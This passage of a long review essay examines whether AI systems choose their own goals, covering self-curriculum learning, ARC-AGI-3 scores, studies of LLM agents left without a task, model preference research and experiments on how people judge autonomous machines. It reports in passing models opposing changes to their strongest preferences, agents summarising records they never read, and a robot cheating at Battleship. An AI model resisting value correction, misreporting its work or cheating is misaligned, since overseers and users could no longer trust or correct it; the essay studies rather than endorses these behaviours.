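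Colas and colleagues compared this rule with picking tasks at random. The arm that followed learning progress coped better with impossible goals, forgetting and changes to its body. People had written the list of tasks and the test for success at each, so the arm could not decide to arrange the cubes in a pattern of its own. An observer might still say that it got bored with easy tasks and gave up on hopeless ones.

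### Language models that set their own exercises

The arm could keep a separate record for each of a few kinds of task. This doesn't work for thousands of goals written in ordinary language, because an agent would try each one too rarely to measure progress. People can sort the goals into groups first, but then they have done part of the choosing.

In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a goal and predicts its own chance of success. An older saved version of the estimator also makes a prediction for that goal, and the difference between the two is the estimated progress. Because the model learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, practice at growing one plant also changes its predictions about other plants.

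They tested the method in Little-Zoo, a small text-only world where the agent picks things up and grows plants and animals. It can grow a lion only if the scene contains everything needed at each step, including water to grow plants. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only about 25 involved growing carnivores. The agent used a model with 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and made 500,000 attempts in each of eight training runs.

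The method was the only one to reach a 90% success rate in every category without people sorting the goals. An agent with human-made groups learned faster because people had put all the impossible goals into one group, which it could easily skip. The new method predicted success on unseen goals nearly as well as the human-made groups did, with an average error of 0.11 against 0.09. Keeping a separate record for each goal gave an error of 0.53. A machine can therefore take over some of the decisions about what is worth practising, at least in a tidy artificial world. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the findings to real-world settings.

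The agent in Little-Zoo still chose from a list. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write its own exercises. The model alternates between proposing programming problems and solving them. To solve one, it has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code in Python checks that each problem is valid and each answer is right.

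The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

- if the solver always or never succeeds, the reward is 0;
- otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate.

A problem that the solver gets right in 5 of 10 attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.5, and one it gets right only once earns 0.9. The formula gives the highest reward to problems the solver can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours problems of moderate difficulty. The rule also measures difficulty at one moment, whereas the robot arm's rule measured change. If the solver can do little more than guess the answer, with a one-in-ten chance of being right, the proposer could in principle keep earning 0.9 for similar problems while the solver learned nothing. The arm's rule would soon stop favouring such a problem, because the success rate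 would stay at a tenth.

The method still raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 40.2 to 50.4 across coding and mathematics tests. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its kind, which had learned from problems that people collected. The model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only programming. Gains varied among other models, and one from the Llama family gained only 3.2 points. The Llama model also occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment".

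The "zero" in the title refers to the exercises. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code before it proposed anything. People also set the checks, the reward and the three kinds of problem, and gave the model one tiny starting program that returns its input.

Other language-model agents choose tasks without a reward for choosing well. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that can take in a user's prompts and feedback but sets its own tasks. The paper concedes that "there is no absolute open-endedness" and aims for agents that appear to choose their own goals within limits their builders set.

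The limits are easier to see in *GenericAgent* (2026), whose agent has a lot of operational autonomy but very little goal autonomy. It starts work by itself once its user has been away for 30 minutes. In an overnight session, it chose and carried out tasks and corrected its own mistakes without explicit instructions. But it chose the tasks by following built-in routines for patrolling the system and improving itself, under a policy that allowed things like inspections and reversible maintenance but ruled out payments and publishing.

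### Finding the goal of a game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that followed François Chollet's grid puzzles, seems at first to test goal-setting directly. The player has to try things, watch what changes, work out what the game is about and plan how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which announced the test, listed "goal acquisition" among the abilities it would require.

The test scores players on efficiency by comparing how many actions people and agents need to succeed (*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, 2026). An agent that finds the solution by chance after thousands of moves therefore gets little credit.

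Scores have risen fast. People can solve all the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The gap comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and can determine what the model sees and remembers. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company. The higher score used a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) likewise counts the test as a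 different environment if a game's description changes or its images are left out, even though the puzzle is the same. Anyone quoting a score should therefore say which harness produced it.

Even a perfect score on the test introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) would not show that a model can choose a goal, because the scoring rewards only finding the goal that the game's designer chose. Suppose the hidden aim of a game is to move every blue tile into a corner. A player who understands this but would rather make a chequerboard has chosen a goal, but scores nothing. The paper defines goal-setting as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions", which could describe both working out the designer's goal and choosing a different one.

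The results show that the best models can now often work out an objective nobody has stated. This refutes one version of the complaint about human-given goals, that a machine can only pursue an objective somebody has spelled out for it. The ability is valuable in an employee too, though we would normally call it understanding the job rather than having goals of one's own.

### What models do without a task

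Other researchers have given agents no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, telling them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a note to itself that started the next one. The agent could also write to a memory and message a human operator, who usually wrote only when it asked something.

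All 18 agents found something to do. Szeider sorted their behaviour into three patterns:

- Seven agents gave themselves projects. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, proposed an algorithm in which ants also leave "negative pheromones" as warnings, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test it. The agent couldn't run the program, but found four bugs by going through it step by step.
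- Four agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its notes instead, and then planned a better experiment.
- Seven agents wrote philosophy about their own nature, including all three that used Claude Opus.

All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while Grok's three runs each followed a different pattern. None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended.

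Szeider thinks these habits most likely reflect training data and not self-awareness. There are also reasons not to treat them as free choices. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it had to choose what to explore, which is itself a broad task. The operator then told the Gemini agent that its function was unguided exploration. Szeider also kept the temperature of most models (a setting that controls how random their word choice is) between 0 and 0.2. At such low settings, a model should behave similarly each time it starts from the same prompt, so three similar runs are weaker evidence of a lasting interest than they seem. Grok, however, varied even at 0.

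Models behave differently when the setting looks like a workplace. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed ten models in public-service scenarios with records to look through but no assigned task. The agent read the records in 96.9% of these open-ended runs, but produced something or took up a task of its own in only 18.7%. The study classified 80.3% of the runs as idle.

When agents had an explicit task, the pattern reversed. They produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%, so some summarized material they hadn't looked at. When the instructions named the material but left the task open, nine of the models behaved almost as they had with no task.

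The agents may have been idle so often because they were waiting for instructions. In 32.4% of the open-ended scenario runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% of runs in an empty sandbox with no scenario. If the models had strong goals of their own, we would expect those goals to show up in both settings. Instead, the models seem to do what suits the situation.

An agent can also keep acting without any goal that an observer could name. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took moments from the middle of real sessions in simulated households, science labs and online shops, and replaced the task with "xxxx". Agents often went on acting, and some noted that the task was missing before they carried on. They still had the record of their earlier actions, so they may just have been continuing a familiar sequence. Activity without instructions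 is therefore poor evidence that an agent has set itself a goal.

Longer experiments might reveal interests that ten cycles can't. *OpenLife* (2026) followed agents that ran on their own for much longer and talked with people and one another on Discord, a chat service. Each agent's unprompted messages became easier to tell apart from the others' over time, and the agents took on different social roles. For example, the others addressed one agent most, while another stayed on the edge of the group.

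These differences may not reflect choice, because agents that build up different memories would probably diverge even if none of them had chosen a direction. The agents also fell short at sustained work on their own initiative. The paper attributes this partly to inadequate machinery for such work and partly to agents having almost no way to earn money in the outside world. A machine that earns enough to pay for its own electricity therefore still seems some way off.

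### Whether models have stable preferences

A model's behaviour in its free time would be stronger evidence of its goals if the same preferences also appeared when it had to choose between options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, listed 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They paired the outcomes and had 23 models pick one from each pair. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

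They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single scale of value. In their formula, the value of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

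Preferences fit on a single scale only if they mostly don't run in circles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but juice to tea, has no consistent ranking. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked these models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

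Developers would hardly have asked for some of these preferences. In GPT-4o's choices, for example, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The same model may deny having such a preference if asked directly. Larger models also had similar preferences to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, nobody chose these preferences, but the models didn't form them independently either.

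Several later studies question how much these rankings mean. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the assumption that a model has one ranking and that any inconsistencies are random noise. The inconsistencies remained even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. As the title suggests, several rankings may predict the choices better than one. A person might likewise rank restaurants by taste on some evenings and by price on others. If a model has several rankings, it is unclear which one shows what the model values.

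The wording of questions is another problem. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who found that models' scores for cultural values were highly unstable when the format or phrasing of the questions changed. Averaging over many versions of a question gives a steadier result, but it can also hide how much the model's answers change with the wording.

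Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) tested whether these preferences affect anything else the models do. They used the choices of seven models to rank outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, by how much each model preferred them. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

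Entries for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because those entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the models to try hard. The models also took some account of what a sponsor would fund. When the cause was harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached.

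These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model works toward whatever it ranks highly, but they don't show that its rankings are meaningless. A professional translator may care which of two charities benefits from her work and still translate equally well for both. The models may also have had no reason to believe the sponsor was real.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose, instead of using imaginary sponsors. The models tended to pick the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred professional and technical jobs to jobs in real estate. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

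Wang and colleagues also let models write about anything they liked, then composed questions that would lead to similar writing. Nearly every model preferred answering these "leisure" questions to any other kind. Both halves of the experiment may be measuring the same thing, because if training makes a model likely to write about a subject, it may also make the model likely to pick a question about it.

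Wang and colleagues consider many of these preferences "emergent", meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, yet the models avoid such tasks. But rewarding a model for finishing a dull task doesn't reward it for choosing that task over an alternative, and the text it learned from includes many complaints about dull work. Several models also showed a strong bias toward an option's position on the page, which could distort the results, though Wang and colleagues corrected for this statistically.

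*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' behaviour substantially better than the preferences they stated. The evidence so far supports the view that models have stable tendencies to choose some things over others within a given kind of test. There is much weaker evidence that a model carries a single set of values into all its work, which is what people usually mean when they say that someone has goals.

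### Where the choosing stops

All these choices depend on something that people supplied. The robot arm practised pushing because it was making progress at it, but Colas and colleagues wrote the rule that favoured progress. They could have let the arm choose between that rule and another, such as one that favoured novelty. The arm would then have needed a way to compare the two rules, and they would have had to supply that too or leave the choice to chance.

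*Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the same point about curious and autotelic agents in general. They can do many different things without a fixed task, but "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". The paper therefore examines what an already capable agent does when no reward or curriculum marks any activity as worthwhile. Engineers still influence such an agent through its training. Szeider's agents had no score to raise, but their training had made some ways of filling the time much more likely than others.

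The regress doesn't by itself separate machines from people, who never chose to be curious. It does show that "the machine chose its own goal" can describe very different amounts of choice:

| System | What it chose | What people had settled | Goal autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm of Colas and colleagues | Which task to practise | The kinds of task, the tests for success and the value of progress | Selecting from a fixed set |
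| Little-Zoo agent of Gaven and colleagues | Which of 25,000 goals to practise | The goals and the value of progress | Selecting from a much larger fixed set |
| Self-taught model of Zhao and colleagues | The content of new problems | Three kinds of problem, the checks and the reward | Inventing goals of a fixed kind |
| Overnight agent in *GenericAgent* | Which maintenance jobs to do | The routines and the limits | Selecting within a policy |
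| ARC-AGI-3 player | How to explore and how to win | The hidden goal | Choosing subgoals only |
| Agents of Szeider | A subject or project | The invitation to explore, and the training | Inventing goals of almost any kind |
| Models of Mazeika and colleagues | Which outcome to prefer | The options and the training | Ranking outcomes, without having to pursue them |

It is also hard to say whether the goals in the first three rows are final goals or subgoals. During a single attempt at stacking cubes, the arm's reward depends only on whether it stacks them, so stacking looks like a final goal. But over the whole course of learning, the arm mostly drops stacking once it stops bringing progress, as one would expect of a subgoal.

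None of these systems clearly revised a final goal, which would be the most demanding kind of goal autonomy. The arm can stop pursuing stacking, but it cannot reject learning as a goal. Mazeika and colleagues asked models how they would value futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to losing the preferences they held most strongly. But these answers were about imagined futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say they do not indicate that present models actively resist having their values changed.

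## Experiments on how autonomy changes the way people judge machines

People who use a machine rarely know how it came to have its goal, so they judge it by what it does and what they are told about it. Researchers can therefore describe the same machine to one group as following orders and to another as deciding for itself, then compare the two groups' judgements. If human-given goals keep people from calling machines intelligent, the group told that the machine decides for itself should rate it as more intelligent. Several experiments come close to this comparison, but most measure judgements about minds, trust or danger rather than intelligence.

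### Agency and experience

*Mind perception* is the degree to which observers credit something with mental capacities. Gray, Gray and Wegner (*Dimensions of Mind Perception*, 2007) showed people photos and short descriptions of characters, including humans, animals, a robot and God, and asked them to compare the characters' mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions. *Experience* covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, joy, desire and consciousness. *Agency* covered seven: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. People rated a dog high in experience and low in agency, a robot moderate in agency and low in experience, and an ordinary adult high in both.

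Psychologists who use this scheme mean something slightly different by agency than philosophers do. The scheme lists desire under experience, and nothing it lists under agency involves choosing a goal. Someone could therefore give the coding agent a high agency score while believing it wants nothing. In this scheme, a critic who complains that a machine has no wishes of its own is mostly denying that it has experience.

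Machines usually score higher on agency than on experience, according to a review of earlier work in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). In one study it describes, people rated eight products, including the Roomba, Siri and a humanoid robot called Atlas, and gave all of them less agency than a frog. Beam, a screen on wheels that lets a distant person talk and move around, scored lowest on agency. That fits the idea that people discount a machine when a human controls it, but the score may also reflect that Beam does little more than a video call.

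Recent systems get higher ratings, but the pattern is the same, with agency rated above experience. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, stopped people at fairs, shops and a museum and asked what they thought of AI in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After a 15-minute chat with an AI companion, people rated that companion 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience.

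### An assistant that changed its own goal

The most thorough experiments on autonomy and perceived minds come from Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They wanted to separate autonomy, which they define as the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI usually mix the two.

Three pilot studies, with 374 American participants in total, examined what ordinary people mean by words such as "autonomy". Participants defined autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control. When they ranked capacities, the ones they tied to autonomy included free will, making one's own choices and changing one's goals. Goal autonomy is therefore part, but only part, of what people already understand by the word.

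In the first experiment, 254 participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Half read that Corion could never turn itself on and did not act independently. In their example, a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room and Corion stayed off until someone needed a new calculation. The other half read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently. In their example, the breeze led Corion to turn itself on, change its goal from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat, and keep reading for a long time.

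Everyone then read the same story about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. Finally, participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind, and answered questions about AI in general.

Pauketat and colleagues reported the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. Average perceived autonomy was 74.74 out of 100 for the independent Corion and 11.58 for the other Corion. The standard deviation was about 19.8, so *d* is 63.16 / 19.8, or 3.2, which is large enough to show that readers had taken in the description.

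We can also turn *d* into a probability. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the one who read about the independent Corion will give the higher rating with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the same function as in the formula for models' preferences.

| What participants rated | *d* | Chance that the reader of the independent version gives the higher rating |
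| --- | --- | --- |
| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 | 99% |
| Corion's mind | 1.47 | 85% |
| Corion's sentience | 1.30 | 82% |
| How well people should treat AIs | 0.44 | 62% |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 59% |
| Whether AI is harmful | 0.28 | 58% |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12, not significant | 53% |

The effect on perceived mind is very large for an experiment that changed only a page of text. But the mind scale averages six items, some about thinking (such as "thinking analytically") and some about feeling (such as "having feelings"), so it doesn't measure intelligence alone. Scores on it correlated strongly with perceived sentience, at 0.84 in this experiment and up to 0.89 in the others. A participant who decided that Corion had feelings could therefore give it a much higher mind score without thinking it any more intelligent.

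The two descriptions differed in more than who chose the goal. The independent Corion could switch itself on, start conversations and act without anyone's help, while the other Corion could do less on its own than any assistant on sale today. A coding agent falls between the two because it acts independently toward a goal that a user typed in. No participant read about an assistant like that, so the experiment can't separate the effect of operational autonomy from the effect of goal autonomy.

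### When readers also learn whether the machine feels

In the second experiment, with 256 new participants, Pauketat and colleagues described Corion's feelings instead of its independence. One version had no sensations, moods or emotions. The other felt intense pleasure at the cool breeze and stayed content for a long time. Participants attributed more mind to the version with feelings, and the difference was even larger than in the first experiment (*d* = 2.14). They also rated it as more autonomous (*d* = 1.64), although the text had not described it as more independent. The autonomy questions included whether Corion could decide its own goals, so people apparently infer something about a machine's goals from its pleasure and moods.

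In the third experiment (741 participants) and the fourth (1,451), each participant read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth repeated the third without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case participants had associated other ideas with those words.

These experiments help to explain the first one. We can compare the experiments by how much of the variation in people's ratings a description accounts for. With two groups of equal size, this share is *d*²/(*d*² + 4), so a *d* of 1.30 corresponds to 1.69 / 5.69, or about 30%. For the later experiments, Pauketat and colleagues reported a similar measure that excludes the variation caused by the other description.

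| Description and rating | When readers learned only about that trait | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy on perceived mind | 35% | 14% | 11% |
| Autonomy on perceived sentience | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Sentience on perceived mind | 53% | 61% | 49% |
| Sentience on perceived autonomy | 40% | 5% | 4% |

People who read only that Corion acted independently seem to have assumed it had feelings. Readers who were told whether Corion had feelings mostly believed what they were told, and autonomy had much less effect on how much mind they perceived. The comparison is imperfect because the samples differed and the third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release, when readers may have had other machines in mind. Even so, much of the large effect in the first experiment probably came from readers assuming that Corion had feelings.

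People who hear that a machine chose its own goal may be more inclined to sympathise with it without thinking any better of its reasoning. Machines that set their own goals might therefore not win over sceptics of machine intelligence.

After Pauketat and colleagues controlled for feelings, autonomy still accounted for 11% to 14% of the variation in perceived mind, which is more than a small effect. The effect may come from the scale's items about thinking, which would bring it closer to a judgement of intelligence, but the combined score doesn't separate those items from the others. People attributed the most mind to Corion when it was both autonomous and sentient, and the least when it was neither.

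Pauketat and colleagues then pooled 42 effects from all four experiments. The average *d* was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages overstate the effects on people's attitudes because they include the very large effects of each description on the trait it described. Sentience still had a larger average effect than autonomy when the researchers left out perceived autonomy and perceived sentience.

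Corion is fictional, and Pauketat and colleagues admit that people may react differently to a page of text than to a machine they use. They also point out that some of the combinations are hard to imagine. Readers know of machines that act independently without feeling anything, such as a Roomba, but a machine that feels and can't act for itself is unfamiliar even from films.

### Autonomy and threat

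Sentience generally influenced people's judgements more than autonomy did, but perceived harm was the main exception. Participants rated, for example, whether robots and AIs may harm future generations. Autonomy raised these ratings in all three experiments that varied it, though only slightly. In the largest experiment, it accounted for about 0.3% of the variation. Sentience raised perceived harm in the second experiment but had no clear effect in the third or fourth. The exploratory analyses suggest this may be because sentient machines frighten people mainly when they assume the machines also act for themselves.

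An earlier study, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), reached a similar conclusion about robots. It examined how perceived autonomy affects *realistic threats*, which are to things like jobs, safety and resources, and *symbolic threats*, which are to people's identity and sense of being unique. According to Pauketat and colleagues' account, describing a robot as autonomous increased both kinds of perceived threat and made people more negative about robots as a whole.

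Autonomy made Złotowski and colleagues' participants more willing to halt robotics research, but it never changed support for bans in the Corion experiments. The questions may explain the difference. One of Pauketat and colleagues' three items was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and a person could be alarmed by an assistant that ignores its calculations without having any view on such a ban. People who rated AI as more harmful did tend to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, even though one page about Corion changed only the harm ratings.

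A sense of threat might raise or lower people's judgements of a machine's intelligence. A machine that people fear may seem cleverer, because a stupid one would be less dangerous. But a threat to human uniqueness could also lead people to look for reasons to deny that the machine is intelligent, as Santoro and Monin's experiments on human attributes suggest. None of these studies collected intelligence ratings that could show which happens.

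### Robots that people believe are autonomous

Robots allow a cleaner test. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a hidden operator controls the robot, and researchers can tell half the participants that it is running by itself. The robot behaves the same way for everyone, so any difference between the two groups' ratings should come from what participants believe about its autonomy.

In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues studied 33 students and university employees. Each participant arranged small boxes and towers in a model of a room, then taught a person and a humanoid robot, one after the other, to copy the arrangement at full size. An operator controlled the robot by wearing a suit that transmitted the operator's movements to the robot. The researchers told some participants that the robot was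 autonomous and the others that a human was controlling it.

Participants thought the human learner understood them better than the robot did, rating them 6.79 and 6.27 out of 7. But they gave similar ratings for understanding to the supposedly autonomous robot and the openly remote-controlled one. This is odd, because anyone who knew a person was operating the robot should have expected it to understand as well as a person. Bennett and colleagues conclude that people saw the remote-controlled robot as less intelligent than the human, but they asked participants about capability, comprehension and understanding, not intelligence.

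People who believed they had taught a remote-controlled robot remembered their arrangement as more complex than people who believed they had taught an autonomous one, with average ratings of 4.00 and 2.53 out of 7. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the first group may have given the learner more of the credit for succeeding, while the second assumed that the task must have been easy. If so, the second group discounted the task's difficulty much as people discounted the difficulty of chess after Deep Blue, though on a very small scale. However, the first group also used about 205 words to instruct the robot, compared with 73 in the second, and a task may feel more complex simply because it took more explaining.

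A more recent experiment also found little effect from perceived autonomy. For *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues invited 33 people to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, where a robot called Pepper asked them to show identification, feed a cat, play Sudoku and dance. An operator controlled Pepper in every session. People who believed it was autonomous rated it as more sincere than the others did (6.36 against 5.16), but not significantly more capable, reliable, ethical, competent or warm. They were also no more likely to do what it asked.

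Fallahi and colleagues made twelve such comparisons. If belief made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The result for sincerity may therefore be due to chance. However, all seven questionnaire ratings favoured the autonomous robot, which might reflect a real effect too small for the study to detect. It might also reflect annoyance, because an experimenter interrupted the other group five times to "check" the remote-controlled robot.

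Neither study was large enough to reliably detect a modest effect. As a rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to detect an effect of size *d* four times out of five. With 16 people per group, *d* would have to be about 1. The independent Corion raised concern about how people treat AIs by 0.44. If belief in autonomy raised perceived competence by the same amount, a study would need about 83 people per group to detect it.

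The one positive result for intelligence comes from Choi, Kim and Kwak (2014), as reported by Bennett and colleagues. People considered a robot more intelligent if they had heard that it was autonomous than if they knew that a person was operating it. But the participants only exchanged a brief greeting with the robot, and the difference might disappear in a longer meeting where people could see what it can do.

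Even a strong, repeatable result of this kind would not support the complaint about human-given goals, because an operator who moves a robot's arms supplies the whole method as well as the goal. Observers are right to give the robot no credit in that case, and their reasoning is the same as Lovelace's about the Analytical Engine. In Bennett and colleagues' experiment, the participant chose the arrangement whether or not the robot seemed autonomous, so the goal didn't vary.

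When robots actually differ in autonomy, their performance usually differs too. *Human perception in social tasks* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta, 2026) compared a robot run by a language model with the same robot under human control. The human operators did better at tasks that needed spatial awareness and an understanding of context, as expected, since the autonomous robot had no visual input. But people preferred the autonomous robot for tasks that needed quick access to a wide range of information. Their opinions seem to have depended on how useful each version was for the task.

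A robot can also seem more autonomous because of how it talks. In *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 76 people played a game in which a distant robot gathered coloured resources for them. In one round the robot asked which colour to collect next, in another it proposed a colour for approval, and in another it announced its choice. On average, people rated its autonomy at 4.10 out of 7 when it asked, 4.43 when it proposed and 4.86 when it announced.

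Their questionnaire follows a definition of autonomy that covers goals "either given to or created by the robot", but some of its items distinguish between the two. The robot that announced its choices scored higher for planning, acting and making its own choices, but no higher on the goal items, including one on whether the robot can set goals for itself. Sousa Silva and colleagues had expected a difference there and wonder whether the items were good enough. A simpler explanation is that the participants were right to see no difference. However the robot talked, it was collecting resources so that they could finish the game, and they may have noticed that choosing orange before pink only set a subgoal.

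### A robot that broke the rules

A machine can also show independence by disobeying. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed 179 people videos of a player called Kevin winning at Battleship, a game in which each player tries to guess where the other's ships are. Some viewers saw a human Kevin, and the rest saw a small humanoid robot. Kevin kept to the rules in one video, but in another he cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire and calling the shot a miss.

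Viewers rated Kevin's intelligence and cleverness out of 7, and the researchers averaged the two.

| Player | Kept to the rules | Cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Robot | 4.95 | 5.22 |

Cheating slightly lowered viewers' opinion of the human's intelligence and slightly raised their opinion of the robot's. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, although cheating had no average effect across both players. Viewers also rated the robot as more intelligent than the human overall, which Ullman and colleagues had not predicted. They suggest that viewers compared each player with a typical member of its kind, and so rated the robot as clever for a robot. They also suspect that the robot's cheating surprised viewers, and this surprise may wear off.

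This is one of the few experiments in which a machine departs from its instructions, performs equally well either way and is rated for intelligence. But the robot's goal was to win at Battleship in both videos, and cheating was only a forbidden way to reach it, so the experiment doesn't test how people judge a machine that sets its own goals. Cheating may also look like evidence of skill, since the robot had to detect the threat to its ship and work out that it could move the ship. A robot that stopped playing and began sorting the pieces by size would be a better test, but it would no longer be winning, so the two robots' performance would not be equal.

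### How people infer intelligence from behaviour

Knowing what observers normally look for would help predict whether a goal's origin matters to them. *Outcome or Strategy?* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) studied this with animated films of a mouse searching a maze for food. The mouse knows the layout of the rooms but not where the food is, so an intelligent mouse should look first where it can check the most space for the least walking. This plan sometimes finds the food at once and sometimes only in the last room.

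Kryven and colleagues generated the films with a program that gives each possible move a value *Q* and chooses move *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(*Q*ₐ/τ) / Σ exp(*Q*/τ),

where the sum runs over all the available moves and τ controls how erratic the mouse is. Suppose there are two doors, with invented values of 0.52 and 0.50. If τ is 0.01, the mouse takes the better door 88% of the time. If τ is 0.1, it does so only 55% of the time. Other versions of the mouse forgot where they had been, or started with a correct hunch about where the food was.

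An observer can also use a mouse's choices to infer what kind of mouse it is. Suppose we think a mouse is equally likely to be the careful kind, which picks the better door 88% of the time, or the kind that picks at random. If it picks the better door three times in a row, the probability that it is careful rises to 0.88³ / (0.88³ + 0.5³), or about 0.85. Like the calculation about skill in the argument over credit, this one doesn't depend on who chose the goal. But the observer must know what the goal is, because the better door for finding food may be the worse one for finding the way out.

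In the first experiment, 12 people rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5, and they judged the plan and largely ignored the result. Mice that planned well scored 4.7 if they found the food quickly and 4.6 if they were unlucky. A mouse that searched less sensibly but found the food quickly because of its hunch scored 3.9. An erratic, forgetful mouse scored 1.6.

In the second experiment, 30 people took part online, and this time they rated lucky mice higher on average than unlucky ones that planned equally well. The participants seemed to fall into two groups. Nineteen judged the mice by strategy, regardless of luck. The other eleven judged by outcome and rated the lucky planner about one and a half points above the unlucky one. When the film stopped before the mouse found anything, the first group still preferred the better plan, while the second had no preference.

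These samples were small, but later work broadly agrees with the findings. *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) describes three further experiments in which people used both plans and outcomes to judge intelligence, and could judge a plan without seeing how it ended. How much weight a person gave to each was related to cognitive reflection, the ability to question one's first intuitive answer. People seem to use the outcome as a shortcut when they lack the time or information to assess the plan.

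Both habits should favour a capable machine whose goal came from a person. People who judge by outcome will see that it succeeded, and those who judge by planning will think less of it only if somebody else supplied the plan. But Kryven and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an observer has two questions to ask, whether this is the best goal for the agent and whether this is the best way to reach it. Their films dealt only with the second, because the goal was always food, which is an obvious goal for a mouse.

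### An experiment on who chose the goal

A limited literature search found no experiment in which people rate the intelligence of machines that perform equally well and differ only in who chose their goal. The search may have missed one, because research on how people judge machines is scattered across psychology, robotics and computer science.

The maze films would need few changes. All participants could watch the same films of a robot looking for a battery. Half would learn that the robot had decided to look for the battery, and half that its operator had told it to. If the first group rated the robot more intelligent, the difference could not come from how well it searched.

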